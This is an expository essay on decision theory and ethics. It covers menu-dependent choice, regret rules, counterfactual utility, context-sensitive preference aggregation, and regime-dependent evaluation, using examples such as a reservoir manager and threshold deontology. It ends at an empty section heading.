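*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket (y) or nothing (x), and takes nothing out of politeness. If there were a second apple (z), the guest would take y. The guest therefore prefers x to y on the menu {x, y}, but y to x on the menu {x, y, z}. Scores for x and y that don't depend on the menu cannot produce both rankings.

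The guest may violate the contraction property, which requires that someone who chooses an option from a menu also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. Anyone who maximises a fixed ranking satisfies this property.

Some reversals of this kind are not a problem for a fixed score. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses another of Sen's examples, in which someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The longer menu is evidence about the acquaintance, and expected utility theory allows evidence to change how good it is to go to tea. A second apple, by contrast, matters because it changes what politeness requires, not because it is evidence about the first apple.

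The state of the chooser can change what money is worth. Suppose someone has an even chance of being healthy or ill next year, and an extra 1,000 dollars would be worth 3 units of utility if they are healthy and can travel, but 1 unit if they are ill. A contract that pays 1,000 dollars if they are healthy then has an expected utility of 1.5, and one that pays 1,000 dollars if they are ill has 0.5. (Someone facing large medical bills might prefer the second contract.) More money is better in both states, so the ranking of amounts stays the same. But a score that depends only on the amount is the same for both contracts, since each offers an even chance of 1,000 dollars.

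This kind of dependence is hard to detect from choices. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same in both states would conclude that this person expected to be healthy with probability 3/4, because the ratio of 3/4 to 1/4 is the same as that of 1.5 to 0.5. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes the general problem that a high value may reflect either a likely state or a high utility in that state.

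To see how a reference point can change a ranking, suppose someone values a gain of g dollars at √g and a loss of g dollars at −2√g. They receive 1,000 dollars and can then choose either 500 more for certain or a 50% chance of 1,000 more. The sure gain is worth 22.4 and the gamble 15.8, so they take the sure gain. Now suppose they receive 2,000 dollars instead and must either give back 500 or accept a 50% chance of giving back 1,000. The sure loss is worth −44.7 and the gamble −31.6, so they gamble. Counting the initial payment, both choices are between 1,500 dollars for certain and an equal chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

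The guest can easily defend both choices about the apple, but defending both choices about the money is much harder because the final amounts are the same. Similar questions arise when a choice depends on a person's history. For example, the clarinettist may take a badly paid legal job only if they never gave up a better-paid one.

### Regret and the removal of an option

Some decision rules depend on the menu by design. Suppose a trader can sell one product at a summer fair and has no idea how likely rain is. The trader's regret is the gap between the profit from the chosen product and the highest profit available in the same weather. The rule of minimax regret is to choose the product whose largest possible regret is smallest. With profits in hundreds of dollars, the figures might be:

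| Product | Profit in sun | Profit in rain | Largest regret, all three available | Largest regret, no ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 5 | 0 | 3 | – |
| Lemonade | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Coffee | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

With all three products available, lemonade ranks above coffee, because coffee has a regret of 4 on a sunny day, when it earns 4 less than ice cream. If the ice-cream supplier cancels, the best possible profit on a sunny day falls from 5 to 3, and coffee's largest regret falls to 2. Coffee then ranks above lemonade, although the trader has learned nothing about the weather and neither product's profits have changed.

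The profits are one player's payoffs in a game from *Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti, 2023), with the weather replacing the opponent's move. In the original game, the player thinks the probability of the second column is between 25 and 100 per cent. The three options then tie, but removing the first leaves the third as the only best choice. Galeazzi and Marti contrast this with the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, under which removing an option never changes how the others compare. For example, coffee's worst profit is 1 and lemonade's is 0, whatever else the trader could sell.

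Whether the reversal is reasonable depends on why the trader minimises regret. If missing a large profit would make the trader miserable, removing the ice cream removes a possible cause of misery. If minimax regret is just a way of choosing without probabilities, it's hard to see why a product the trader can't sell should matter.

### What would have happened otherwise

Doctors who aim to do no harm also compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Many people think it's worse to kill a patient with a new drug when the standard treatment would have worked than to let a patient die whom only the new drug would have saved. A counterfactual utility function can express this view because it scores a decision by what would happen under each available decision.

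Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, argue that such functions can give absurd advice. A player has a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose the two guns are independent, and that switching counts as +½ if it saves the player's life and −1 if it kills them. It saves the player with probability 1/6 · 6/7 = 6/42 and kills them with probability 5/6 · 1/7 = 5/42, so its expected score is

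½ · 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21.

The player should therefore keep the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil blame this on a violation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

Koch and colleagues reply that the axioms do hold if they are applied to longer descriptions, which specify the decision and what each available decision would have led to. The difference is clearest in a case where preferences form a cycle. Three independent lotteries each have three equally likely prizes:

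- a yields 2, 4 or 9.
- b yields 1, 6 or 8.
- c yields 3, 5 or 7.

Suppose lotteries a, b and c each have three equally likely outcomes, and a choice between two of them scores 1 if the chosen lottery yields more than the other would have, and 0 otherwise. Then a is better than b, because it yields more in 5 of the 9 combinations of outcomes. For the same reason, b is better than c, and c is better than a. No scores assigned to the lotteries themselves can represent this cycle. But "a when the alternative was b" is a different object from "a when the alternative was c". The first has an expected score of 5/9 and the second 4/9. Expected scores rank all six such objects without a cycle, with three at 5/9 and three at 4/9.

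This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't make keeping the more dangerous gun any more sensible. Koch and colleagues accept that the utility function looks nonsensical in that setting, but argue that the same numbers look reasonable for a judge choosing between pretrial release and cash bail. Suppose 83 per cent of people would avoid rearrest if released and 86 per cent would under cash bail. If the two results are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 14 per cent of cases and causes one in 12 per cent. A judge who gives twice as much weight to harm the state causes as to harm it fails to prevent would choose release.

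Gelman and Mikhaeil draw a similar distinction. Suppose one snakebite antidote fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and another fails in the 1/7 who have a different one. Switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the first antidote would have saved, which isn't true of switching guns. For the guns, they suggest calculating each option's chance of survival before applying the double weight. Switching then scores ½ · (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, so the player should switch. Koch and colleagues object that the utility function can be extended from outcomes to probabilities in more than one way, and that another extension gives −1/21 again.

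Both papers therefore accept that a utility function can suit one kind of situation and not another. This is close to what defenders of regime-dependent evaluation believe, although one could also include the relevant difference between situations in the description of the outcomes.

Koch and colleagues also restate a theorem on when pairwise choices between lotteries are sure to be free of cycles. If the utility function treats the two options symmetrically, it must have the form

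u(result of the chosen option) + h(both results),

where h is the same whichever option the agent chooses. But then h cancels out and only the ordinary utility u affects the choice. So if comparisons with the unchosen option make any difference to an agent's choices, cycles among the lotteries are possible.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individuals' preferences into a social ranking can satisfy a certain set of conditions together. The social ranking must be complete and transitive, it must respect unanimous preferences, and no individual may dictate it. The choice from a menu may also depend only on people's preferences among the options on that menu, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow also assumed menu independence, meaning that the same social ranking applies to every menu.

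They replace Arrow's first four conditions with stronger ones. The social ranking must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, respect unanimity in a strong form, and treat individuals anonymously. They conclude that a rational, benevolent and impartial rule must be sensitive to context, so we have to weaken either menu independence or the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Their case against the latter uses David Pearce's example of five children in a kindergarten. Four of them prefer x to y because they get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth prefers y, having an illness that is fatal under x but not under y. The children's rankings of x and y seem to favour x because they don't show how much is at stake for each child. We can express this by adding four unavailable outcomes, in each of which a different one of the other four children dies instead.

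Peitler and Schlag derive two rules that put the children's utilities on a common scale and then add them up. The menu-contingent rule gives each child's worst option on the menu a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. The setting-contingent rule gives these scores to each child's worst and best of all possible options, whether or not they are available.

Suppose that a child's score runs from 0 for death to 1 for 1,001 toys, that having one toy fewer lowers the score by 0.001, and that the fifth child also gets 1,000 toys under y. The setting-contingent rule gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 4.995, so the fifth child lives. But if x and y are the only options, the menu-contingent rule gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 1, so the fifth child dies. Adding the four other fatal outcomes to the menu reverses the ranking, even though nobody would choose any of them. The menu-contingent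 rule satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Pearce's example was meant to discredit.

The argument supports regimes less than it seems to. The setting-contingent rule gives each option the same score on every menu. It depends on context only through people's preferences about unavailable options. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't imply that a good social ranking must change with the menu.

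Peitler and Schlag conclude that no single rule suits every purpose. They recommend the menu-contingent rule for bargaining, where options that nobody would agree to shouldn't count, and the setting-contingent rule for public policy. They warn that a planner who may tailor the context to each application can justify almost any social choice, so they suggest limiting planners to these two rules.

Even this limit leaves a good deal of discretion. A planner who declared the four other deaths impossible, and counted only x and y as possible options, would get x from the setting-contingent rule too. (Whoever draws the boundary between regimes has a similar opportunity.)

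### The redescription reply

Defenders of a single score have a general answer to all these cases:

1. We can write whatever matters about the context into the description of the outcome.
2. The ranking of these enriched outcomes is the same in every context.
3. A fixed ranking of outcomes can be represented by a single score.

So a single score covers every context.

The reply works well for the dinner guest. If "taking the last apple" scores 0, "taking nothing" scores 1, and "taking an apple and leaving another" scores 2, the scores produce both of the guest's choices. We can likewise distinguish 1,000 dollars in health from 1,000 dollars in illness, and 1,500 dollars after a gain from 1,500 dollars after a loss.

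A single score can also represent some rules that look like regimes. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent who considers only legal ways of making money unless some illegal one pays more than a threshold, in which case the agent takes whatever pays most. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 dollars. We can score all legal options, and illegal options that pay more than 10,000 dollars, by what they pay, and give all other illegal options a score of −1. As long as no option loses money, the agent always maximises this one score, despite seeming to switch rules at the threshold.

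*Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020) reports that the philosopher Richard Bradley largely endorses the strategy as a defence against the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes. However, each of the strategy's premises faces objections.

### Which differences may count

The first premise is too permissive if the description of an outcome may include any difference at all, because any pattern of choices, however erratic, then maximises a single score. We can write the whole menu into every outcome, and give a score of 1 to whatever the person chose from each menu and 0 to everything else. Different menus then have no outcomes in common, so the contraction property can't rule anything out. In 1968 Howard Raiffa complained of a similar move that "no longer is zero the same as zero".

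Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out John Broome's version of the problem. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could only have gone to Rome. If we treat these as two different ways of staying at home, his ranking is:

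home (instead of Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (instead of mountaineering).

The cycle is gone, but the same method would remove any cycle. Broome therefore limits which differences count. Two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we may draw as many distinctions as we like, but must be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in ways that don't justify a preference. On either version, the guest's politeness probably counts, but the order in which someone receives and gives back money probably doesn't, so the two choices about 1,500 dollars remain inconsistent.

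This answer raises a problem, which Broome explores in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009). Followers of David Hume hold that no preference is irrational on its own, and moderate ones add that some patterns of preferences are irrational. If Broome is right, the moderates' requirement of consistency rules nothing out unless they also accept that some individual preferences are irrational, which they deny. Mamou replies that decision theory starts from a description containing everything relevant to the agent and doesn't cover whether that description is legitimate. That may save the moderates' position, but someone still has to judge whether the description is legitimate.

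James Dreier proposed asking what the agent actually cares about. Maurice is consistent if he would rather stay at home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering, and inconsistent if he never noticed the cycle in his preferences. Baccelli and Mongin prefer Dreier's test to Broome's principle, because politeness might justify a choice without being the chooser's reason for it. They admit the test is hard to apply in complicated cases.

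Mamou objects that Dreier's test can also give the wrong answer. Mauricette has the same preference cycle as Maurice, but only because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. For her, Rome is the option that changes with the alternative. She fails the test, yet her preferences seem no less reasonable than Maurice's. Dreier could test every such comparison, but then people would have to consider a great many imaginary choices to count as rational.

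Economists sometimes limit redescription more formally. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) study shops that highlight some products, for example with a "best-seller" label. In their model, a label can raise but never lower the value of the product that carries it, and it doesn't affect other products' values. With two products, there are four ways to assign labels (neither, either one, or both) and therefore 16 possible patterns of choice. Only six fit the model. In two of them, the customer always chooses the same product. In the other four, the customer chooses the labelled product whenever exactly one has a label, and the patterns differ only in what the customer chooses when neither or both do. So a score that depends on context can still be testable, if we specify in advance how context may affect it.

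Regimes need their boundaries stated in advance for the same reason, so the danger of emptiness doesn't favour either side.

### Half-finished redescriptions

Baccelli and Mongin's own objections are different, and the Allais paradox illustrates them best. Suppose the gambles are decided by drawing one of 100 numbered balls. Someone who turns down a certain 1 million wins 5 million on balls 1 to 10, nothing on ball 11, and 1 million on the rest. Drawing ball 11 would be bitterly disappointing. In the other pair of gambles, the one offering 5 million also pays nothing on ball 11, but it pays nothing on 89 other balls too, so there is less to regret. If "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" are different outcomes, the usual preferences no longer conflict.

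This redescription is incomplete, because someone who takes the certain million and then sees ball 7 should regret missing 5 million. Once we include every regret, the result depends on how they balance. The redescription is also logically trivial, because the axiom survives only by no longer applying to the pair of choices. Baccelli and Mongin want a stronger defence, in which the axiom and the first preference together imply the second. They find that a fully developed theory of regret can either preserve the axiom or reproduce the Allais preferences, but not both.

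Koch and colleagues reproduce a closely related pattern without violating independence. Most people prefer 3,000 dollars for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. A utility function that weighs regret more heavily than rejoicing can fit both preferences. But the descriptions now include the decision itself, so the two gambles in the second choice no longer have a common part that independence would allow us to cancel. Independence still holds, but it doesn't connect the two choices, which is Baccelli and Mongin's objection.

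### Outcomes that can't occur

The second premise is that all the enriched outcomes have a fixed ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires this ranking to cover every pair of outcomes and every lottery over them. The guest must therefore be able to compare "taking the last apple" with "taking an apple and leaving another", although no basket offers both. The axioms even cover the contradictory outcome of taking the last apple from a full bowl. The same problem arises for Maurice, who can't stay at home instead of going to Rome when he is choosing between mountaineering and staying at home.

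We can try to imagine such choices, as Dreier suggests, but nobody can observe them. If outcomes from one context never occur alongside outcomes from another, even in a lottery, we could multiply all the scores in one context by 10, or add 100 to them, without changing any choice. The "single score" would then be several unrelated scores in one list, much like a separate utility function for each regime.

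However, some choices do require comparisons between contexts. A guest who hasn't yet seen the basket faces a lottery over how many apples it holds. Koch and colleagues give the example of an official who can afford to introduce a policy in only one of two cities, and so must compare decisions made in different circumstances. The objection applies only to comparisons that no such choice requires.

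The second premise can also fail because people change how they rank outcomes that are already fully described. Peitler and Schlag discuss people who give extra weight to the present. Suppose someone counts anything they receive today at full value and anything later at half. On Monday, 10 dollars on Tuesday is worth 5 to them and 15 dollars on Wednesday is worth 7.5, so they prefer to wait for the 15. On Tuesday, the 10 dollars is worth 10 and the 15 dollars is still worth 7.5, so they prefer the 10. Both outcomes already include their dates. Only the day on which the person ranks them has changed, and that day isn't a feature of either outcome.

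### Gaps and priorities remain

Even a ranking that never changes may be impossible to represent with a score, so the third premise needs the conditions of the representation theorem, including completeness. Redescribing the outcomes doesn't make an incomplete ranking complete. Someone who can't rank a legal career against a musical one won't find it easier when the description mentions which other careers were available. Adding such detail may even create new gaps, since there are more outcomes to compare.

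Adding context to the descriptions of outcomes does not restore continuity either. A ferry passenger who gives safety absolute priority does so whatever the available options and whatever their mood, so there is no difference in context to add.

When all three premises hold, a single score exists, but it may still be a poor description of how the person decides. Hedges and colleagues point out that a general rule, such as "first rule out what isn't socially acceptable, then choose the best of what remains", is easy to state once and combine with other aims. An analyst who uses scores instead has to derive them separately for each problem, and again whenever the social norms change. Hedges and colleagues prefer to represent the rule directly, as a function from the whole decision problem to the acceptable outcomes.

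The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would instead keep the simple rule of expected utility and put any constraints on the utility function. But he grants that defining utility only over material goods and revising the rule may be more convenient for some applications. This is a modest argument for regimes, since it concerns convenience and not what a score can represent.

Sen accepts that a person who follows a strict moral rule can be represented as if maximising a preference, but he denies that the person must desire the result. In the scores above, taking nothing gets 1 and taking the last apple gets 0, even if the guest is hungry and wants the apple.

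## How a regime-dependent evaluation is structured

A regime-dependent evaluation has a set of regimes, an assignment rule that places every situation in exactly one of them, and an evaluation rule for each regime. It also needs a bridging rule for cases where the agent isn't sure which regime applies, or where different options lead into different regimes.

Applied work often includes the first three parts. *Deep numerical schemes for systems of Ergodic BSDEs* (2026), a study of investment, gives each market state its own utility function, and the investor's utility jumps to a different function whenever the state changes. The bridging rule is easy to forget, but it causes some of the worst problems.

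### A reservoir with two rules

Suppose the manager of a reservoir must choose one of three plans for releasing water over the coming year:

| Plan | Chance of running dry | Revenue (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4% | 0 |
| Y | 1.2% | 5 |
| Z | 2.0% | 10 |

The regime boundary is a storage level of 40 per cent of capacity. Above it, revenue decides, so Z wins. Below it, safety comes first and revenue only breaks ties, so X wins. (In practice the risks would rise as storage fell, but let's hold them fixed so that only the rule changes.)

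A single score gives the same verdicts. Score each plan by

revenue − w · risk,

where risk is in percentage points and the weight w depends on storage. Going from X to Y, or from Y to Z, adds 5 to revenue and 0.8 points to risk, so all three plans tie when w = 5/0.8 = 6.25. Z wins at any lower weight and X at any higher one. If w is 1 above the boundary, the scores of X, Y and Z are −0.4, 3.8 and 8. If w is 10 below it, they are −4, −7 and −10. The score even gets the runner-up right.

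This is another redescription, in which the outcome includes the storage level. As with the ferry crossings, how large the weight must be depends on the options. If an engineer proposed a fourth plan, with a 0.5 per cent risk and a revenue of 4, the manager would have to raise w above 40 to keep safety first. But for any fixed list of plans, a manager with one score can make the same choices as a manager with two rules.

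### Allowing a tolerance

Few managers would give up 10 million to cut the risk from 0.41 to 0.40 per cent, even with the reservoir low. Suppose that below the boundary the manager ignores differences in risk of up to one percentage point, and lets revenue decide in those cases. Comparing the plans two at a time gives:

- Y beats X, because their risks differ by only 0.8 points and Y earns more.
- Z beats Y, because their risks also differ by only 0.8 points and Z earns more.
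- X beats Z, because their risks differ by 1.6 points and X is safer.

Whichever plan the manager picks, another one beats it. No set of scores for the plans can represent this cycle, but that hardly favours the rule, since the cycle exposes the manager to a money pump.

The manager could instead compare each plan's risk with that of the safest plan available, rule out any plan more than one percentage point riskier, and choose the plan with the highest revenue among the rest. With all three plans on offer, the cut-off is 1.4 per cent, which excludes Z, so the manager chooses Y. If X drops out, the cut-off rises to 2.2 per cent and the manager chooses Z. The choice between Y and Z therefore depends on whether X is on offer, even though the manager never chooses X. This violates the contraction property, as the dinner guest's choice of an apple did. One could defend it in the same way, by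 arguing that the extra risk of Z is easier to avoid when X is available, and that perhaps people have a stronger complaint about a risk that was easy to avoid.

The plan chosen also depends on the order of comparison. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) discusses a condition called path independence, under which splitting a menu into parts, choosing from each part and then choosing among the winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once. The manager's rule violates this condition, and whoever sets the order can get any of the three plans. If a committee compares Y and Z first, Z wins and then loses to X. If it starts with X and Y, Y wins and then loses to Z. If it starts with X and Z, X wins and then loses to Y.

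Fixed bands avoid both the cycle and the dependence on the menu. Suppose the first band covers risks of up to 1 per cent, the second covers risks above 1 and up to 2 per cent, and so on, and we rank plans by band, then by revenue within each band. X comes first, Z second and Y third, whatever other plans are available. But a single score can now produce the same ranking. For plans with revenues between 0 and 10, we can subtract 11 from the revenue for each band after the first, which gives X 0, Z −1 and Y −6. Bands also let tiny differences in risk decide the ranking again, because 0.99 and 1.01 per cent fall in different bands while 1.01 and 2.00 per cent share one.

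### What sets the regime

A regime can depend on circumstances, such as the reservoir's storage level, the driver's fuel light or a declared state of emergency. It can also depend on what is at stake or how much the agent knows. A dry summer can change all three for the reservoir manager by lowering storage, putting more people at risk of losing their supply, and making forecasts based on past rainfall less reliable.

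*Which Methods Are Useful to Justify Public Policies?* (Hirsch Hadorn, 2021) offers a case for basing regimes on stakes. Cost–benefit analysis puts a price on each outcome of a policy, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. This assumes that gains in one respect can make up for losses in another. But if an ecosystem close to a critical threshold provides something that people need and can't replace, nothing can adequately compensate for further losses. Hirsch Hadorn concludes that no valuation method is best in general, and that anyone who picks a method for a policy issue has to justify that choice separately. In a regime-dependent evaluation, the assignment rule determines the method, so the rule needs this separate justification.

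Decision theorists divide regimes based on knowledge into risk, where the probabilities are known, uncertainty, where they are only partly known, and ignorance, where nothing is known about them. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, sets out how much information different decision rules need. Maximising expected utility requires a single probability for each state of the world and a cardinal utility for each outcome. Other rules use a set of probability functions, which are sometimes weighted. Judging options by their worst case requires no probabilities, and neither does dominance, which favours an option that does at least as well as another in every state and better in some. It therefore seems natural to choose a rule according to the information available.

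Suppose the reservoir can run dry only in a drought, and that the chance of this during a drought is 4 per cent under X, 12 per cent under Y and 20 per cent under Z. If the chance of a drought is 10 per cent, we get the original figures. Suppose also that the reservoir is fairly full, so w is 4.

| What the manager knows about the chance of a drought | Rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 10% | Expected score | −1.6 | 0.2 | 2 |
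| It is between 5% and 30% | Lowest expected score in the range | −4.8 | −9.4 | −14 |
| Nothing | Lowest expected score at any chance | −16 | −43 | −70 |

The manager chooses Z when the forecast is good and X when it is poor, with the same values throughout. This doesn't require a change of rule, because the cautious rule for Ellsberg's urn, which takes the lowest expected score compatible with the evidence, covers all three rows. When the probability is known, there is only one expected score to consider. Stewart similarly treats complete ignorance as a limiting case, in which every probability function is compatible with the evidence. So differences in knowledge alone don't seem to require regimes.

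Even under deep uncertainty, a cautious rule must meet ordinary standards of consistency. Stewart examines a version of the precautionary principle on which a plan with a higher chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, and two plans with equal chances of catastrophe are both acceptable. Suppose a plan has a 1 per cent chance of running dry, a 60 per cent chance of low revenue and a 39 per cent chance of high revenue. Swapping the last two chances makes the plan plainly better, but the principle still counts both versions as acceptable because the chance of catastrophe is the same. Stewart proves that this conflict arises even if some probabilities and some values are incomparable. A manager who uses revenue to break ties avoids this particular conflict, because it comes from the part of the principle about equal chances.

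Helgeson is mainly interested in how people list the options and divide the future into states before they apply a rule, which can matter more than the choice of rule. If the manager's states are "runs dry" and "doesn't run dry", every plan's worst case is running dry, and a rule that picks the best worst case selects Z, the riskiest plan, because Z at least brings in revenue. If the states are "drought" and "no drought", and the manager scores each plan by its expected result in each state, the same rule selects X, the safest plan.

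Many methods for deep uncertainty therefore concentrate on choosing states well. Helgeson describes a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The researchers began with the existing system and a target of a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in any given year. They then worked backwards to find which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the system miss the target. This divides all future climates into two states, "too dry" and "wet enough", and climate scientists need only judge how likely each is. The division loses detail, since "too dry" covers both climates in which the system just misses the target and climates in which it fails every other year. It also suits only the existing system, because a larger reservoir would miss the target under different conditions.

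### Problems at the boundary

The manager chooses Z when the reservoir is 40.1 per cent full and X when it is 39.9 per cent full. A single score can produce an equally sudden switch. Suppose w is 250 divided by the storage percentage, so that it rises smoothly as the reservoir empties and equals 6.25 at 40 per cent. The best plan still changes from Z to X at 40 per cent.

The two approaches differ in how much the switch matters. With the smooth weight, Z leads X by 0.025 at 40.1 per cent and trails by 0.025 at 39.9 per cent, so near the boundary it hardly matters which plan the manager chooses. With a weight of 1 above the boundary and 10 below, Z goes from leading by 8.4 to trailing by 6, so a misread gauge has serious consequences by the manager's own standards.

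A large jump also gives managers a reason to manipulate the reading. A manager at 39.9 per cent who wants the revenue could borrow a little water from a neighbouring reservoir on the day of the reading. With the smooth weight, the manager would gain almost nothing by doing this. But an outsider can check a storage level more easily than a weight, and a manager who is allowed to choose the weight could cheat by picking a favourable one.

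There may be a good reason to put the boundary at 40 per cent rather than 38. For instance, storage below 40 per cent might expose an intake pipe and cut off half the city's supply. But then the consequences of low storage change at that point, and an ordinary score for those consequences would change there too. If nothing changes at 40 per cent, the line is arbitrary, though it may still be useful because, like a speed limit, it is easy to follow and enforce.

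Another problem with a limit on probability is that acts permitted individually can together exceed it. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018) considers the rule that one may act if the chance of violating a moral constraint is below some threshold. If the manager may accept any risk below 1.5 per cent, two independent decisions with risks of 1 per cent each are permissible, but together they carry a risk of 1.99 per cent. Tarsney defends thresholds of this kind by deriving them from stochastic dominance, the principle of preferring an option that gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some. A threshold derived this way would be less open to the charge of arbitrariness than a number someone picked.

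### Not knowing which regime applies

Suppose the gauge breaks, and the manager thinks there is a chance q that storage is below the boundary. The obvious bridging rule is to score the plans in each regime and average. Revenue can serve as the score above the boundary, and −k · risk below it, where k is some positive number. Each plan's average is then

(1 − q) · revenue − q · k · risk.

Any positive k gives the right ranking below the boundary, so the manager never had to choose a value, but now the choice affects the ranking. At q = 1/2, Z ranks first if k is 1, with an average of 4 against −0.2 for X. If k is 10, X ranks first, with an average of −2 against −5 for Z. The number k is an exchange rate between revenue and safety, and the two regimes were supposed to make such a rate unnecessary.

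We could try to avoid choosing k by scoring the plans in each regime from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, much as Peitler and Schlag's menu-contingent rule does for people. The revenues span 10 and the risks span 1.6, so this sets k at 10/1.6 = 6.25. But the exchange rate then depends on which plans are available.

If safety has absolute priority below the boundary, no finite k is high enough for every possible plan. But if k is effectively infinite, any chance of being below the boundary outweighs any amount of revenue. Because no gauge is perfect, the manager would always choose X, and the revenue regime would never affect the decision. The manager could instead act on whichever regime is more likely. This requires no common scale, but it treats a 49 per cent chance of low storage the same as no chance.

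Options can also lead into different regimes. Releasing more water this year might create a 30 per cent chance of starting next year below the boundary. *Pure Risk* (2026) offers a formal model of such gambles. The model groups outcomes into domains, and the agent maximises expected utility within each domain, using a separate utility function for each. The model splits a gamble across domains into two stages, first the chance of each domain (here 30 and 70 per cent) and then the chances of the outcomes within it. Independence holds within each domain, and a more limited version of it applies to mixtures across domains. The agent can therefore treat the risk of changing domain differently from the risks within one.

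This is a proper bridging rule, but the model also requires preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous over all gambles, including those that cross domains. Continuity rules out an agent who gives safety absolute priority in one domain.

Hammond gives conditions under which a family of rankings can be represented together as expected utility. Each ranking must be complete, transitive and satisfy independence, and the family must satisfy a strict form of the sure-thing principle, continuity and some further assumptions. An agent with several rankings may therefore still have a coherent scale behind them. The manager's problem is that the two rules include nothing that relates one to the other.

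### Moral rules that yield

Threshold deontology is the hardest case for this structure. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as torturing an innocent person, are wrong even if they have better consequences than the alternatives. Threshold deontologists agree, but only until enough is at stake, after which consequences determine whether an act is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example that someone may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies in between. The threshold may be fixed, or it may rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

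In threshold deontology, it is especially hard to justify where the threshold is placed. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) describes Larry Alexander's basic worry as a suspicion that thresholds are ad hoc, added only to save a theory from counterexamples. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) reports that Thomas Nagel suggested about fifty lives as the threshold for killing one innocent person. Cook would locate thresholds by averaging people's considered moral judgments. Alexander has objected that even if almost everyone's intuition favoured a threshold of 56, we would need a deeper explanation of why that should settle it. Cook replies that the theory only aims to systematise common-sense morality. That may justify having a threshold somewhere, but people's judgments would probably vary widely, and their average would be no less arbitrary than nearby numbers.

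Alexander's more original objections, from *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), grant the theory a precise threshold. He supposes that police may torture one innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake. Cook discusses three of his cases:

- A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb. The police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 lives are now at stake, so it seems the police have to stop.
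- There are 99 hostages, so the police may not torture the mother. They trick a disabled man into moving close to the bomb. With 100 lives at stake, they torture her and save everyone, including the man, who was at some risk of injury where he was before.
- There are 100 hostages, and the police torture the terrorist's innocent brother and sister, unsure whether torturing one would be enough. They may torture one person to save 100 but not two, so whose rights have they violated?

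In the first case, Cook thinks the police should continue, because the whole process saves 100 people and that justifies the torture. If the terrorist stopped talking after revealing fifty locations, the torture would never have been permissible. This removes the paradox, but the police can't know whether they are acting permissibly until they finish. The number of people now in danger also doesn't determine the regime. When 99 hostages are in danger, the police must go on if they started with 100, but may not begin if there were only 99 to start with.

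Cook answers the second case by arguing that luring the man is wrong in itself, since it uses him as a means to torture someone else. That seems right, but Cook also accepts that the police may torture the mother once the man is there. So anyone willing to commit that wrong can still create the emergency that permits the torture.

For comparison, a score could count each death as 1 and the torture of an innocent person as 99.5, where lower totals are better. This matches Alexander's threshold, since torturing the mother is better than letting 100 people die and worse than letting 99 die. Luring the man, however, doesn't improve the total, which is 99 if the police do nothing and 99.5 if they lure him and torture the mother. Once he is in danger, torturing her is the better option, but police who plan ahead wouldn't put him there. The first case is also less puzzling if the wrong of torture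 grows with its length. When a tenth of it is over, the rest adds about 90, which is less than 99 deaths. In the third case, torturing both siblings adds 199 to prevent 100 deaths, so it's wrong, although the score doesn't show whose rights the police violated.

On this reading, the threshold is just a heavy weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sliding-scale version of threshold deontology may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own acts. Spector (2021), in *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology*, also classes threshold deontology as a scalar structure, unlike theories that settle conflicts by hierarchy or derogation.

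A threshold deontologist can avoid this by holding that ordinary consequentialism takes over at the threshold. Torture then counts as one harm among others. With 100 lives at stake, the police may torture both siblings and perhaps ten other people, but with 99 they may not touch anyone. This version does change the rule at the threshold, but few people drawn to deontology would want it. The encyclopedia notes that it's unclear how a threshold deontologist should reason past the threshold, and much of the theory's appeal may depend on leaving that unclear.

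### Filtering before ranking

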